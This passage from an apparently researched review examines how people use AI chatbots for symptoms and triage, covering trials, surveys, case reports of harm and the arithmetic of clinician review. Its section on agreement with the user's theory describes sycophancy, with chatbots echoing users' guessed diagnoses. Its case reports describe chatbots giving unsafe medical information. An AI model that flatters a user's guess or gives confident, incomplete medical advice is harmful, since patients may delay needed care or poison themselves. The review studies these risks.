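All three models in the Oxford trial are more than two years old, so it is fair to object that the trial tested obsolete products. The objection is strongest for dispositions. Even with the full scenario, the models chose the right one only 56% of the time, so participants who copied them perfectly would still have been wrong in almost half of cases. With a more accurate model, participants could get more dispositions right by copying it.

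The objection is weaker for naming conditions. The models alone already did this about 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge can't help much, yet their users still did worse than people with a search engine. Models could help by asking better questions and making the important part of the answer hard to miss. Newer models may do both, but those in the CARE-Bench test seldom asked for information they lacked.

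Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the registration of a much larger trial, with 6,360 adults, that might have given some answers. Each participant read one of 48 vignettes, listed up to three possible causes and chose a level of care. They then consulted either a search engine or DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM, and answered again. The researchers gave the same vignettes to 33 experienced physicians and to four models working alone.

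Participants answered twice, so the results could show how many of them took up good advice, which the Oxford trial couldn't show. According to Huazhong University of Science and Technology, the experiment ran from 27 April to 1 July 2025. The registry lists it as completed but gives no results, and none appear to have been published.

The trial's results will need careful reading when they appear. The researchers excluded anyone in the LLM group who finished in under six minutes, but the cut-off for the search group was three minutes. If the participants who hurried were also careless, this difference could make the LLM look better than it is. The trial also used versions of DeepSeek, v3 and r1, that are no longer new.

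*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a systematic review of 19 relevant studies, found that the triage accuracy of symptom checkers ranged from under 12% to about 90%. As Ding and Wang (2026) point out in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, this research has generally tested the systems and laypeople separately. So it is still unknown whether people make better decisions about care with a current chatbot than with a web search. The Oxford trial is good evidence that testing a model on its own can't settle that question.

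### Agreement with the user's own theory

People often bring a theory about their symptoms to the chatbot. Several Oxford participants asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, tested how people respond when an AI agrees or disagrees with their diagnosis. They asked 81 people in Germany, mostly under 35, to read eight short cases. For each case, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded recommendation, which they believed came from an AI, and chose again. The researchers had scripted the recommendations so that half confirmed the participant's choice and half contradicted it, whatever that choice was.

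When the recommendation agreed with participants' own diagnosis, their average confidence rose from 4.46 to 5.42. When it disagreed, their average confidence stayed about the same, and they changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the difference in confidence as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes. But some of it is what a sensible person would do. Suppose a man choosing among three diagnoses is right 50% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, 1,000 cases look like this:

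| | Cases | Chance that he is right | Chance that the AI is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They agree | 450 | 89% | 89% |
| They disagree | 550 | 18% | 73% |

When the AI agrees with the patient, he should become much more confident, because two independent sources rarely make the same mistake. But in 50 of the 450 cases, both are wrong in the same way. This is called false confirmation, and it is dangerous because it gives him less reason to keep looking. If both mistake a serious illness for a harmless one, he may stay at home.

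The calculation depends on the AI reaching its answer independently. If it repeats whatever he suggests, they will agree in all 1,000 cases and he will be right in 500 of them, as often as without it. Its agreement is then no evidence that he is right, but he will probably feel more certain.

Sycophancy is the tendency of LLMs to go along with what a user seems to believe. It varies between models, and a small hint can be enough to trigger it. In the replication of the ChatGPT Health test, for example, a friend's comment on one emergency swayed Claude Opus 4.6 but not GPT-5.2. A user can't see this happening. If the student writes that she thinks she has a migraine and the chatbot replies that migraine is likely, she can't tell whether it would have said so without her guess.

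### Fluent, warm and confident answers

A chatbot gives one coherent answer, while a web search returns several pages that may contradict one another. In *Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools*, Alon and Levkovich (2026) argue that getting a single answer leads people to pay more attention to how clear, specific and confident it seems, and less to where it came from. Of the 27 studies they reviewed, 11 reported that clear presentation encouraged people to use these tools for health questions. Thirteen reported concerns about credibility, the most common barrier to use.

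Clear writing is a poor guide to medical accuracy, because an LLM writes just as fluently when it is wrong. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, asked 300 laypeople to rate answers to medical questions, some written by doctors on an online platform and others by an LLM. Physicians had sorted the LLM's answers by accuracy. Participants couldn't reliably tell which answers came from the AI. They rated its accurate answers above the doctors', and its inaccurate ones about as highly as the doctors'. They were also about as willing to follow the inaccurate answers as the doctors', though some of the inaccurate ones could have harmed them.

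Those participants rated answers but didn't act on them. The result still fits the Oxford transcripts, in which one participant justified a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Friendliness may also make people more likely to accept a chatbot's answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six general-knowledge questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. The researchers told the chatbot to be warm and use emojis with some participants, and left it in its ordinary neutral style for the others. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people would agree with it were about twice as high with the warm version.

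However, warmth had no significant effect on how often people got the answer right. Both findings can be true because a person who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer can still choose another wrong one. Warmth also seemed to increase agreement with correct answers by a similar amount, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong, which would reduce under-reliance as well as increase over-reliance. None of the questions were about health, where a kind tone might matter more to a frightened person.

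The sound of the voice seems to matter less. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues played half the recommendations in an expressive voice, with breaths and hesitations, and the other half in a flat, mechanical one. Participants found the expressive voice warmer and more trustworthy, but it didn't affect how often they changed their diagnosis or how confident they became. They found both voices fairly artificial, so a more lifelike voice might have an effect.

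### Who checks the answer

Users could protect themselves from a persuasive wrong answer by checking it. Yazan and colleagues made checking easy by putting a Google search button next to the chatbot, and they tracked which pages participants visited.

Most participants checked the chatbot's answers either every time or never. Of the 199, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for only some. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check elsewhere. Participants were just as likely to check when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

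Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites was not associated with more accurate answers. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, although this may reflect the kind of person who does so. Participants disagreed with the chatbot more when they thought a question was too hard for it, which made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong but less accurate when it was right.

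Yazan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) on medical questions. People with access to an AI checked other sources less and gave fewer right answers than people without it. Searching the web made the AI users more accurate and less likely to agree blindly with the AI, but they still did worse than the group without AI.

Checking is especially hard in medicine because the user may not know what to look up. If a chatbot tells the student that she probably has a migraine, she can search for migraine and find a page describing severe headache and sensitivity to light. The page is accurate and matches her symptoms, so it reassures her. To find the warning about haemorrhage, she would have to know that "sudden" is important and search for "sudden severe headache".

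### Holding on to a first guess

People also ignore advice that they should follow. In the experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, participants kept their own diagnosis in 176 of the 324 cases where the AI contradicted them, and their confidence in it fell by only 0.36 points on the seven-point scale. If the AI had really been right 80% of the time and the participants 50%, their own diagnosis would have had only an 18% chance of being right in these cases, so their confidence should have fallen much further.

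The participants didn't know how good the AI was, and its recommendations were scripted. The researchers also didn't score any diagnosis as correct, so the experiment shows how strongly people hold on to a first guess, but not how often they were wrong to do so. Those who switched were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

The Oxford trial comes closer to showing that people fail to use good advice, since many participants left out a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. Some may have rejected it, and others may have missed it in a long reply or not understood that it was the important one. Researchers usually call all of these under-reliance, but people who never noticed the advice need a clearer answer, while those who dismissed it need a reason to believe it.

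### Distrust of advice from a machine

Some people discount advice because an AI gave it. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional patient received health advice. They told some participants that the adviser was a human nurse, some that it was an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, and others that it was ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the credibility of the advice at 3.53 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. They also favoured the human nurse, but by a smaller margin, when asked whether the patient should follow the advice.

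People discount AI advice modestly when they know it came from an AI. Participants in Shekar and colleagues' experiment couldn't tell AI answers from doctors' answers, so they had no such reason to discount the AI's. The medical label didn't help the AI nurse, which matters to companies that sell specialised health chatbots.

The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Participants rated accurate advice lower when it went against common expectations, especially when the risk was high. In the high-risk case, a patient had chest discomfort, and the surprising advice was to treat it as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. Landrum and colleagues suggest that such advice needs more explanation.

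Some of this doubt seems healthy. By the threshold rule, a person with chest pain should want strong evidence before following advice to stay at home, whether it comes from a nurse or a machine. It would be more worrying if people equally doubted surprising advice to seek help, but the experiment didn't test that.

People who doubt doctors may be more open to an AI. Those who agreed with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do" tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less benevolent. Both correlations were weak (0.18 and −0.13), and ratings of ChatGPT didn't rise in the same way.

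### Ignoring advice to get help

Evidence that people ignore advice comes from ordinary use. In *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) analysed 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a free symptom checker made by their employer, Infermedica. Visitors could choose a traditional questionnaire or a chat with an LLM. The same statistical engine worked out the advice in both versions, and the LLM only handled the conversation. Some users then answered a survey about what they intended to do.

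| Recommended care | Intended to follow it: chat | Intended to follow it: questionnaire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-care | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| Emergency department | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Ambulance | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| All levels, including outpatient visits | 34.3% | 29.2% |

Most people accepted advice to look after themselves, but about nine in ten of those advised to call an ambulance didn't intend to. This is dangerous because people tend to follow mistaken advice to stay at home and reject correct advice to call an ambulance.

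The benefit of a system's accuracy also depends on how many patients follow its advice. If a system recognises 90% of emergencies but only 24% of those patients follow its advice to go to hospital, about 22% of all emergency patients go on its advice. A system that recognises only 48% of emergencies would send slightly more, 24%, if half of those patients followed its advice.

Still, the table doesn't measure under-reliance directly, because nobody checked whether the advice was right. A cautious symptom checker recommends hospital to many people who don't need it, so some of those who ignored it were surely right. A user who planned to take a taxi to the emergency department instead of calling an ambulance might count as not following the advice. The survey recorded only intentions, and some people may have changed their minds as the pain got worse.

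The chat's apparent advantage is uncertain too. People chose which version to use, and only 54% of those who started the chat finished it, compared with 73% for the questionnaire. Among chat users, 31% answered the survey, compared with 6% of questionnaire users. The people who finished a long chat and then answered a survey may simply have been more willing to listen. Marecka and colleagues acknowledge that the chat users they analysed may have been more engaged than those who gave up.

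### What people say and what they do

People's opinions of chatbots don't reliably match their behaviour. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people about where they get health information online. Stated trust varied little between sources, but only about half of the 63 people who used chatbots had followed the advice, a lower share than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. Only about a fifth had checked the chatbot's information elsewhere, also a lower share than for the other sources. These percentages are imprecise because so few respondents used chatbots.

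In the Oxford trial, people who used GPT-4o chose care no better than the control group and named fewer of the relevant conditions. Yet they were about as confident in their choice, and they were more likely to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes. Nobody had told them the right answers, so they had to judge the LLM mostly by how pleasant the conversation was.

Ding and Wang interviewed 48 people in China who had used AI to interpret their symptoms, then surveyed 546 others. Interviewees said the AI helped them judge how serious an illness was, prepare questions for a doctor and understand the diagnosis afterwards. In the survey, people who rated the AI's explanations more highly also felt better able to judge their symptoms and more involved in their medical appointments.

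Ding and Wang call this improved judgement "calibrated illness appraisal", but they measured only how well people thought they were judging. A man who wrongly believes that his chest pain is indigestion, and feels calmer after a chatbot agrees, would score highly. The survey also included only people who had seen a doctor or another health professional in the previous six months, so it left out anyone who asked a chatbot, felt reassured and never sought care.

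## Using AI instead of seeing a clinician

When someone asks a chatbot about a symptom, feels reassured and stays at home, clinics have no record of it. Davis, a ChatGPT user interviewed by PBS, typically consults it before booking an appointment because it tells her "if something's serious or not". If she doesn't book because it tells her a symptom isn't serious, she has used it instead of a doctor. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from surveys, and the results depend heavily on the questions used.

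### How many people skip a visit

West Health, a group of American non-profit organisations, and the polling company Gallup surveyed 5,660 US adults between 27 October and 22 December 2025. According to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), 25% had used AI for health information or advice. The pollsters asked people who had done so in the past 30 days whether the AI's advice had kept them from seeing a provider they "otherwise would have seen", and 14% said yes. The question had 2,407 respondents, according to West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*.

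West Health describes another 84% as having still seen a provider, but that doesn't follow from their answers. Someone who asked a chatbot how much protein is in lentils and never planned to see a provider would also have answered no.

Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, estimate that the 14% of recent users who reported skipping a visit represent 14 million adults. That would require about 100 million recent users, but West Health puts the number who have ever used AI for health at 66 million, and 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. The survey may have counted AI use in two different ways. The two estimates, 9 million and 14 million, imply that roughly 3–5% of American adults reported skipping a visit in a single month.

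KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults in February and March and asked those who had used AI for health in the past year whether they had followed up with a professional. In Britain, King's College London asked people who had used a chatbot for health whether they had ever decided against seeking professional advice because of a response it gave.

| Survey | What people reported | Who was asked | Share of those asked | Rough share of all adults |
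| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West Health | Skipped a visit because of AI in the past 30 days | 2,407 recent users | 14% | 3–5% |
| KFF | Used AI for physical health, no follow-up | 407 users | 42% | 12% |
| KFF | Used AI for mental health, no follow-up | 234 users | 58% | 9% |
| King's College London | Ever decided against seeking care because of a chatbot | 866 users | 21% | 9% |

KFF's percentages are the highest because its question is the broadest. Someone who looked up how long a cold lasts counts as not having followed up with a doctor, even though they never needed one. West Health and King's College London asked about visits people skipped because of AI, which is closer to substitution, but respondents had to judge what they would have done without it.

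In KFF's poll, 21% of adults aged 18 to 29 had used AI for a physical health question and not followed up, about twice the share among older adults. Overall, 36% of this age group had used AI for physical health, so nearly six in ten of those users didn't follow up, compared with about four in ten users of all ages. For mental health, young users followed up about as often as other users, but a larger share of young adults had asked an AI. These comparisons are rough because the groups are small.

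None of these questions established whether the people who skipped a visit needed care, so a skipped visit for a cold counts the same as one for a lump. Most of the skipped visits were probably harmless, and some saved a patient money and a doctor time. But if 1% of the 9 million people who skipped a visit in a month had something serious, that would be 90,000 people.

The number of people who use AI instead of seeing a clinician may well be growing. In a May 2026 poll, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

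### Who turns to AI, and why

A commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, reported in GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026), argues that people's growing reliance on chatbots is a sign of failing access to healthcare and not simply a preference for the technology. The surveys support this for a minority of users. In West Health's survey, 71% of recent users wanted quick answers and 67% were curious about what the AI would say, while far fewer had trouble getting care:

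- 27% didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% were unable to.
- 21% had no time to make an appointment, and 16% couldn't get access to a provider.
- 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider in the past.
- 18% were too embarrassed to talk to a person.

People could give several reasons, so these groups overlap.

Poorer users are much more likely to turn to AI because of cost. Among recent users with incomes under $24,000, 32% did so because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. Reasons also differ by age. KFF found that 38% of users under 30 gave the lack of a regular provider or an available appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over.

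British patients can see an NHS doctor without paying, but they may have to wait. A quarter of the users surveyed by King's College London put long waits for NHS services among their top three reasons for using AI, and the same share wanted to discuss their health anonymously. Only 11% mentioned the price of private alternatives, and 10% were uncomfortable talking to a professional.

All these percentages cover everyone who used AI for health, including people who saw a doctor the same week, so they don't show why the smaller group skipped a visit. Cost or a reassuring answer from the AI could easily be a more common reason in that group than among all users.

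### Whether AI is better than nothing

Consider again the woman who has no doctor and can't afford to see one. The usual case for letting her rely on a chatbot goes like this:

1. Without the chatbot, she would get no care.
2. Its answer is better than her own guess.
3. Using it doesn't displace care she could have had.
4. So she is better off with it.

The argument sounds obvious in her situation, but people also apply it to others in different situations, where it can fail even if the chatbot gives exactly the same answers.

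Take the 1,000 people with stomach pain from the earlier example, of whom 50 are seriously ill. One chatbot catches 48% of the serious cases and another catches 90%. If everyone does what the chatbot recommends, the number of seriously ill people who see a doctor is as follows:

| What people would do without AI | No chatbot | Weaker chatbot | Better chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody would go | 0 | 24 | 45 |
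| Half would go | 25 | 24 | 45 |
| Everyone would go | 50 | 24 | 45 |

If 50 seriously ill people would all have stayed at home, the weaker chatbot gets 24 of them to a doctor. If all 50 would have gone to a doctor anyway, it keeps 26 of them away. For serious illness, it is therefore an improvement only when fewer than 48% would have gone without it. To determine whether the chatbot is better than nothing, evaluators need to find out what its users would have done without it, as well as test the software.

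Some users would have had no care without AI. The most likely are the 14% who couldn't pay and the 16% who couldn't reach a provider, though even they may have had a pharmacist, a telephone nurse or a search engine. In West Health's survey, 14% of recent users skipped a visit they would otherwise have made, so for them AI replaced a visit rather than filling a gap in care.

The table also rests on the assumption that people can act on the advice. The woman who can't afford a doctor gains little from a chatbot that correctly tells her to see one, unless it persuades her that this time the visit is worth going into debt for. She may gain more from learning how to care for herself and which signs mean she must go to hospital whatever it costs.

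It is less clear that a chatbot's answer is better than a person's own guess. The Oxford trial doesn't settle this, because its control group could look things up. In KFF's May poll, 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell true health information from false in its answers. That confidence may be misplaced, since laypeople have rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers.

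AI advice can also be worse than no advice, because doing nothing is sometimes the safe choice. Comparisons between AI and no advice tend to overlook this. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in *eClinicalMedicine*, cites a study in which chatbots left out emergency precautions about miscarriage and recommended that infants drink water, which can be dangerous for young babies. A parent who had asked nobody might have kept giving the baby milk.

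Whether AI displaces care depends partly on timing. Someone who can't get an appointment for three weeks may sensibly use a chatbot in the meantime. If it reassures her and she then cancels the appointment, she misses care she could have had. Chatbots can also prompt people to seek care. Among the users surveyed by King's College London, 76% said a chatbot had at some point encouraged them to seek professional advice, while 21% said they had decided against seeking it. The same person could report both, and some of those who were encouraged to seek advice may not have done so.

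Ding and Wang's interviewees described both effects. People who worried a lot about their health said AI calmed them, while some who tended to put off going to hospital said it got them to go. One recalled the AI's answer that the problem "shouldn't be delayed", which stopped them from assuming it would clear up. Two-thirds of the interviewees were 25 or younger. The researchers didn't check whether people were right to calm down or to go to hospital.

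To settle the question, researchers would need to know who saw a doctor, how long they waited, and what happened to them. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that the survey and experimental evidence on chatbots for self-diagnosis mostly covers what people intend to do, not whether they followed advice or sought care. A better study would link conversations to medical records and compare users with similar people who had the same symptoms but did not use a chatbot. Companies whose chatbots now connect to medical records could make this much easier.

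### Published cases of harm

Until such studies exist, the most detailed evidence of harm comes from doctors' reports on single patients.

A 60-year-old man came to an American emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that his doctors traced his symptoms to bromide, a chemical that was common in sedatives a century ago. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

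As he improved, he said he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride). He could find advice only on reducing sodium, so he decided to cut out chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have read a true statement and applied it to his diet. If so, he made the decision himself using the chatbot's information, with nobody to point out the mistake. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*,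 a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which the service isn't meant for diagnosis or treatment.

The man wasn't ill when he started, so he had no clinic visit to skip. Without the chatbot he might have kept eating salt, though he might also have found bromide some other way. He was already distilling his own water and following a diet so restrictive that he lacked several vitamins.

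Saenger, Hunger and colleagues (2024) describe the other case in *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*. A 63-year-old man in Switzerland began to have spells of double vision after a procedure for an irregular heartbeat. The doctor who had performed it called them harmless after-effects, but told him to contact a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if they came back.

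They did come back, and he asked ChatGPT instead. He already suspected a stroke and hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. He asked whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure. ChatGPT replied that it was and that it usually passed, but that he should tell his doctor. He stayed at home until a third episode about 24 hours later, when he called an ambulance. The hospital diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can precede a stroke. He went home two days later with no lasting damage.

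Saenger and colleagues then asked ChatGPT whether the disturbance could be a stroke, a question the man had avoided. This time it told them not to delay seeking care. The answer therefore depended heavily on how the question was worded, as it did for the Oxford participants who asked closed questions. The man later called the reply he had received from ChatGPT a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment" and the doctors' explanation "partly incomprehensible".

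The report's title attributes the delay to ChatGPT, which seems too simple because the first doctor's reassurance and the patient's own hopes also contributed. But the case is evidence against the claim that chatbots don't displace medical care, because the patient had been told where to seek care and used ChatGPT's answer as a reason not to go.

These reports show that such harm is possible and how it can happen. They can't show how common it is, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions safely, and journals have little reason to publish cases in which a chatbot correctly sent someone to hospital. They also can't show that AI does worse than doctors. *Prevalence of delayed diagnosis of acute ischemic stroke* found that physicians at one Japanese hospital failed to diagnose and start treating 49 of 408 strokes (12%) at the first contact. That study could give a rate because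 it counted all the strokes, not just the missed ones. Both chatbot cases also involved models that are now several years old, and a current one might well ask why somebody wants to replace chloride.

### Reported benefits

The evidence of benefit covers many people but in little detail. Of the Americans in West Health's survey who used AI for health, 46% said it made them more confident when talking to a provider, 22% that it helped them identify problems earlier, and 19% that it helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. But 11% of recent users said an AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe.

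People can reliably report feeling more confident, but whether a test was unnecessary is a medical question, and a patient who avoided the test may never learn the answer. Similarly, the 11% includes only bad advice that users recognised. For example, the man with double vision would have reported a benefit on the evening he stayed at home.

Ding and Wang recorded a few benefits, including one for an interviewee who had severe tooth pain late at night and couldn't see a dentist until the next day. The interviewee learned from an AI that irrigation, or washing out the infected area, might be an alternative to pulling the tooth. The dentist first recommended extraction but agreed to try irrigation when the patient asked. The patient used AI while waiting for the visit, and the dentist still judged whether irrigation was suitable.

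### Chatbots in place of therapy

Substitution seems more common in mental health, where the users KFF polled were less likely to follow up with a professional. Lack of access to care is probably part of the reason, since 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health, compared with 14% of the insured. In a King's College London survey, 10% of adults in Britain said they had used a chatbot for therapy or wellbeing support instead of seeing a trained professional.

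People who use chatbots for mental health support view them more favorably than the public does. Among British people who use AI this way, 68% thought it had been good for their mental health and 12% thought it had been bad. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of American adults, 36% said chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who seek support for depression, 17% said they do more to help, and a third were unsure.

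In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and gave about half of them access for four weeks while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the group with Therabot. Being on a waiting list is close to having no care, so the trial supports the better-than-nothing argument more directly than any evidence from physical health does. It doesn't show that Therabot works as well as a therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations, which nobody does when someone confides in a general chatbot.

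Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis who had improved little after six weeks of medication. His parents noticed that he had become more secretive and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. He had a treatment team, so he wasn't using the chatbot for lack of care. But withdrawal was also one of his original symptoms, and a single case can't show whether the chatbot use was a cause or an effect of his continuing illness. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, report delusions in a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis, and say it remains unclear how far such cases are new illness or the worsening of an existing one.

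### The next visit

Most people who consult an AI still see a clinician at some point, and they bring the AI's answer with them. Many of Ding and Wang's interviewees presented the AI's suggestions as their own thoughts because they feared that the doctor would feel distrusted and treat them differently. Those who mentioned the AI generally reported fuller explanations and a better conversation, although patients may be more willing to mention it to a doctor who already seems approachable.

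Patients can mislead a doctor by hiding that they have consulted a chatbot. If a chatbot has told a patient that she has a migraine, she may describe her sensitivity to light and forget to say that the pain came on within seconds. A doctor who knows about the chatbot's diagnosis can ask her to start again from the first symptom. Otherwise, the doctor may agree with the diagnosis because it shaped her account.

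When the AI and the doctor agreed, Ding and Wang's interviewees tended to trust the doctor more. When they disagreed over something minor, patients mostly asked questions or saw another doctor. In a more serious disagreement, an AI suggested that a patient's radiating pain could be shingles, but the first physician saw no rash and recommended a breast examination, which found nothing wrong. A second physician then said shingles could cause such pain, and the patient lost some trust in the first. The first physician may still have been right to recommend the examination, because it ruled out something worse.

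Keeping quiet about AI advice is riskier when the advice concerns medicines, since the patient may already be acting on it. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, cite a test in which ChatGPT reported no problem with combining Paxlovid, a Covid treatment, and verapamil, a heart drug, which any prescriber would recognise as dangerous. They argue that American malpractice law may come to require clinicians to ask patients whether they have taken prescribing advice from an AI. Clinicians may need to ask more than once, since the man with bromide poisoning didn't report taking anything when he arrived at the hospital.

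## Clinicians as a check on AI advice

The usual argument for letting AI advise but not act is that a clinician will check the advice before it affects the patient. For this to work, she has to judge the case herself instead of starting from the AI's answer, and notice when that answer is wrong. She needs enough time to check the advice and enough standing to disagree with it. She also has to overrule the AI mostly when it is wrong. This last condition is easy to forget because rejecting good advice looks like caution, even though it can harm the patient.

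### What a review is worth

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. A doctor who reviews them all corrects 60% of the errors (30) and misses the other 20, but she also wrongly overrules 2% of the 950 correct recommendations (19). That leaves 39 patients (3.9%) with a wrong decision, compared with 50 without her review.

If she instead overrules 4% of the right answers, she introduces 38 errors and the total rises to 58 (5.8%), so her patients would be better off if she approved every answer without reading it.

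Let e be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the doctor corrects, and w the share of right answers that she overrules. The share of cases that end wrong is e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w, and review reduces errors only if:

w < (e × c) ÷ (1 − e)

In the example the break-even is 3.2%. It depends heavily on how good the AI is, as the same doctor's results with three different systems show:

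| AI wrong without review | Break-even for right answers overruled | Wrong after review (60% corrected, 2% overruled) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 15% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 2.4% |

A clinician who checks AI advice can halve the errors of a poor system but more than double those of a very good one. To stay useful as AI improves, she has to overrule it less often and judge better when to do so.

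The calculation counts all errors equally, but some are worse than others. If she catches a tenfold overdose and her mistaken objections lead only to extra blood tests for other patients, her review may be worth having even at 5.8%. But nobody can assume that the errors she misses are harmless.

### Trials of doctors with AI

Research on doctors who use LLMs usually starts from a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their normal resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps.

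The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. It had some advantage because the researchers had refined its prompt, while the doctors wrote their own and most of those with access to it had used such tools less than once a month. Still, the doctors gained almost nothing from access to a tool that scored much higher on its own.

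Later trials have mostly found that doctors do better with AI, but not better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of them. In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 raised doctors' scores on decisions about treatment and care, though the doctors took longer and didn't outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with an AI opinion than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs, but they did no better than the AI alone.

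Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested a much newer model in *First, do NOHARM*, which they expanded in 2026. They drew 100 cases from questions that family doctors had sent to specialists, and asked 101 American generalists to write management plans for six cases each. The doctors had no AI for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two, and any tool they liked for the other two. Their plans were better when they had access to AI, but still worse than the plans many AI systems wrote alone.

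When the doctors used GPT-5.4, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 rounds of messages with it and left many of its good recommendations out of their plans. Adding all its suggestions to their own ideas would have beaten both their actual scores and the AI's, so each knew things the other didn't. Some of the gap between the doctors' actual and combined scores may come from the scoring, which counted an action as missing if nobody wrote it down. For example, a busy doctor may not bother to write that she would tell the patient to come back if things got worse.

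In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI. In 477 (9.1%) of the 5,264 readings with the AI, they corrected a diagnosis they had got wrong without it. In another 4,327, they confirmed a correct diagnosis. The remaining 460 readings were apparently still wrong, whereas the AI was wrong in 120. On these figures, using the AI helped the pathologists, but they would have made fewer errors if they had always accepted its diagnosis.

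### Where the pairing won

The clearest result in favour of pairing clinicians with AI comes from medical students. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave three written cases to 68 students in Germany. Those with ChatGPT-4o named the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those with only websites and books. They also did better than the chatbot alone, which was right 71.6% of the time.

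The students beat the chatbot because of one case. Of its 29 wrong answers, 28 concerned a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, which it usually misdiagnosed as the childhood form of arthritis. Before they consulted the chatbot, 73.5% of students got this case right, but only 52.9% did after seeing its answer.

Two students who had the right diagnosis asked the chatbot about the age limit for the childhood disease, then kept their own answer. This was a good check because it reduced a vague disagreement to a factual question they could look up.

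In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw the answers from an AI called CORA with passages from guidelines and textbooks, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time.

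The counts from both experiments fit the formula for review:

| | Dermatology physicians | Rheumatology students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI wrong | 12.5% | 28.4% |
| AI errors that the person avoided | 34% | 48% |
| Right AI answers that the person lost | 10.4% | 11.0% |
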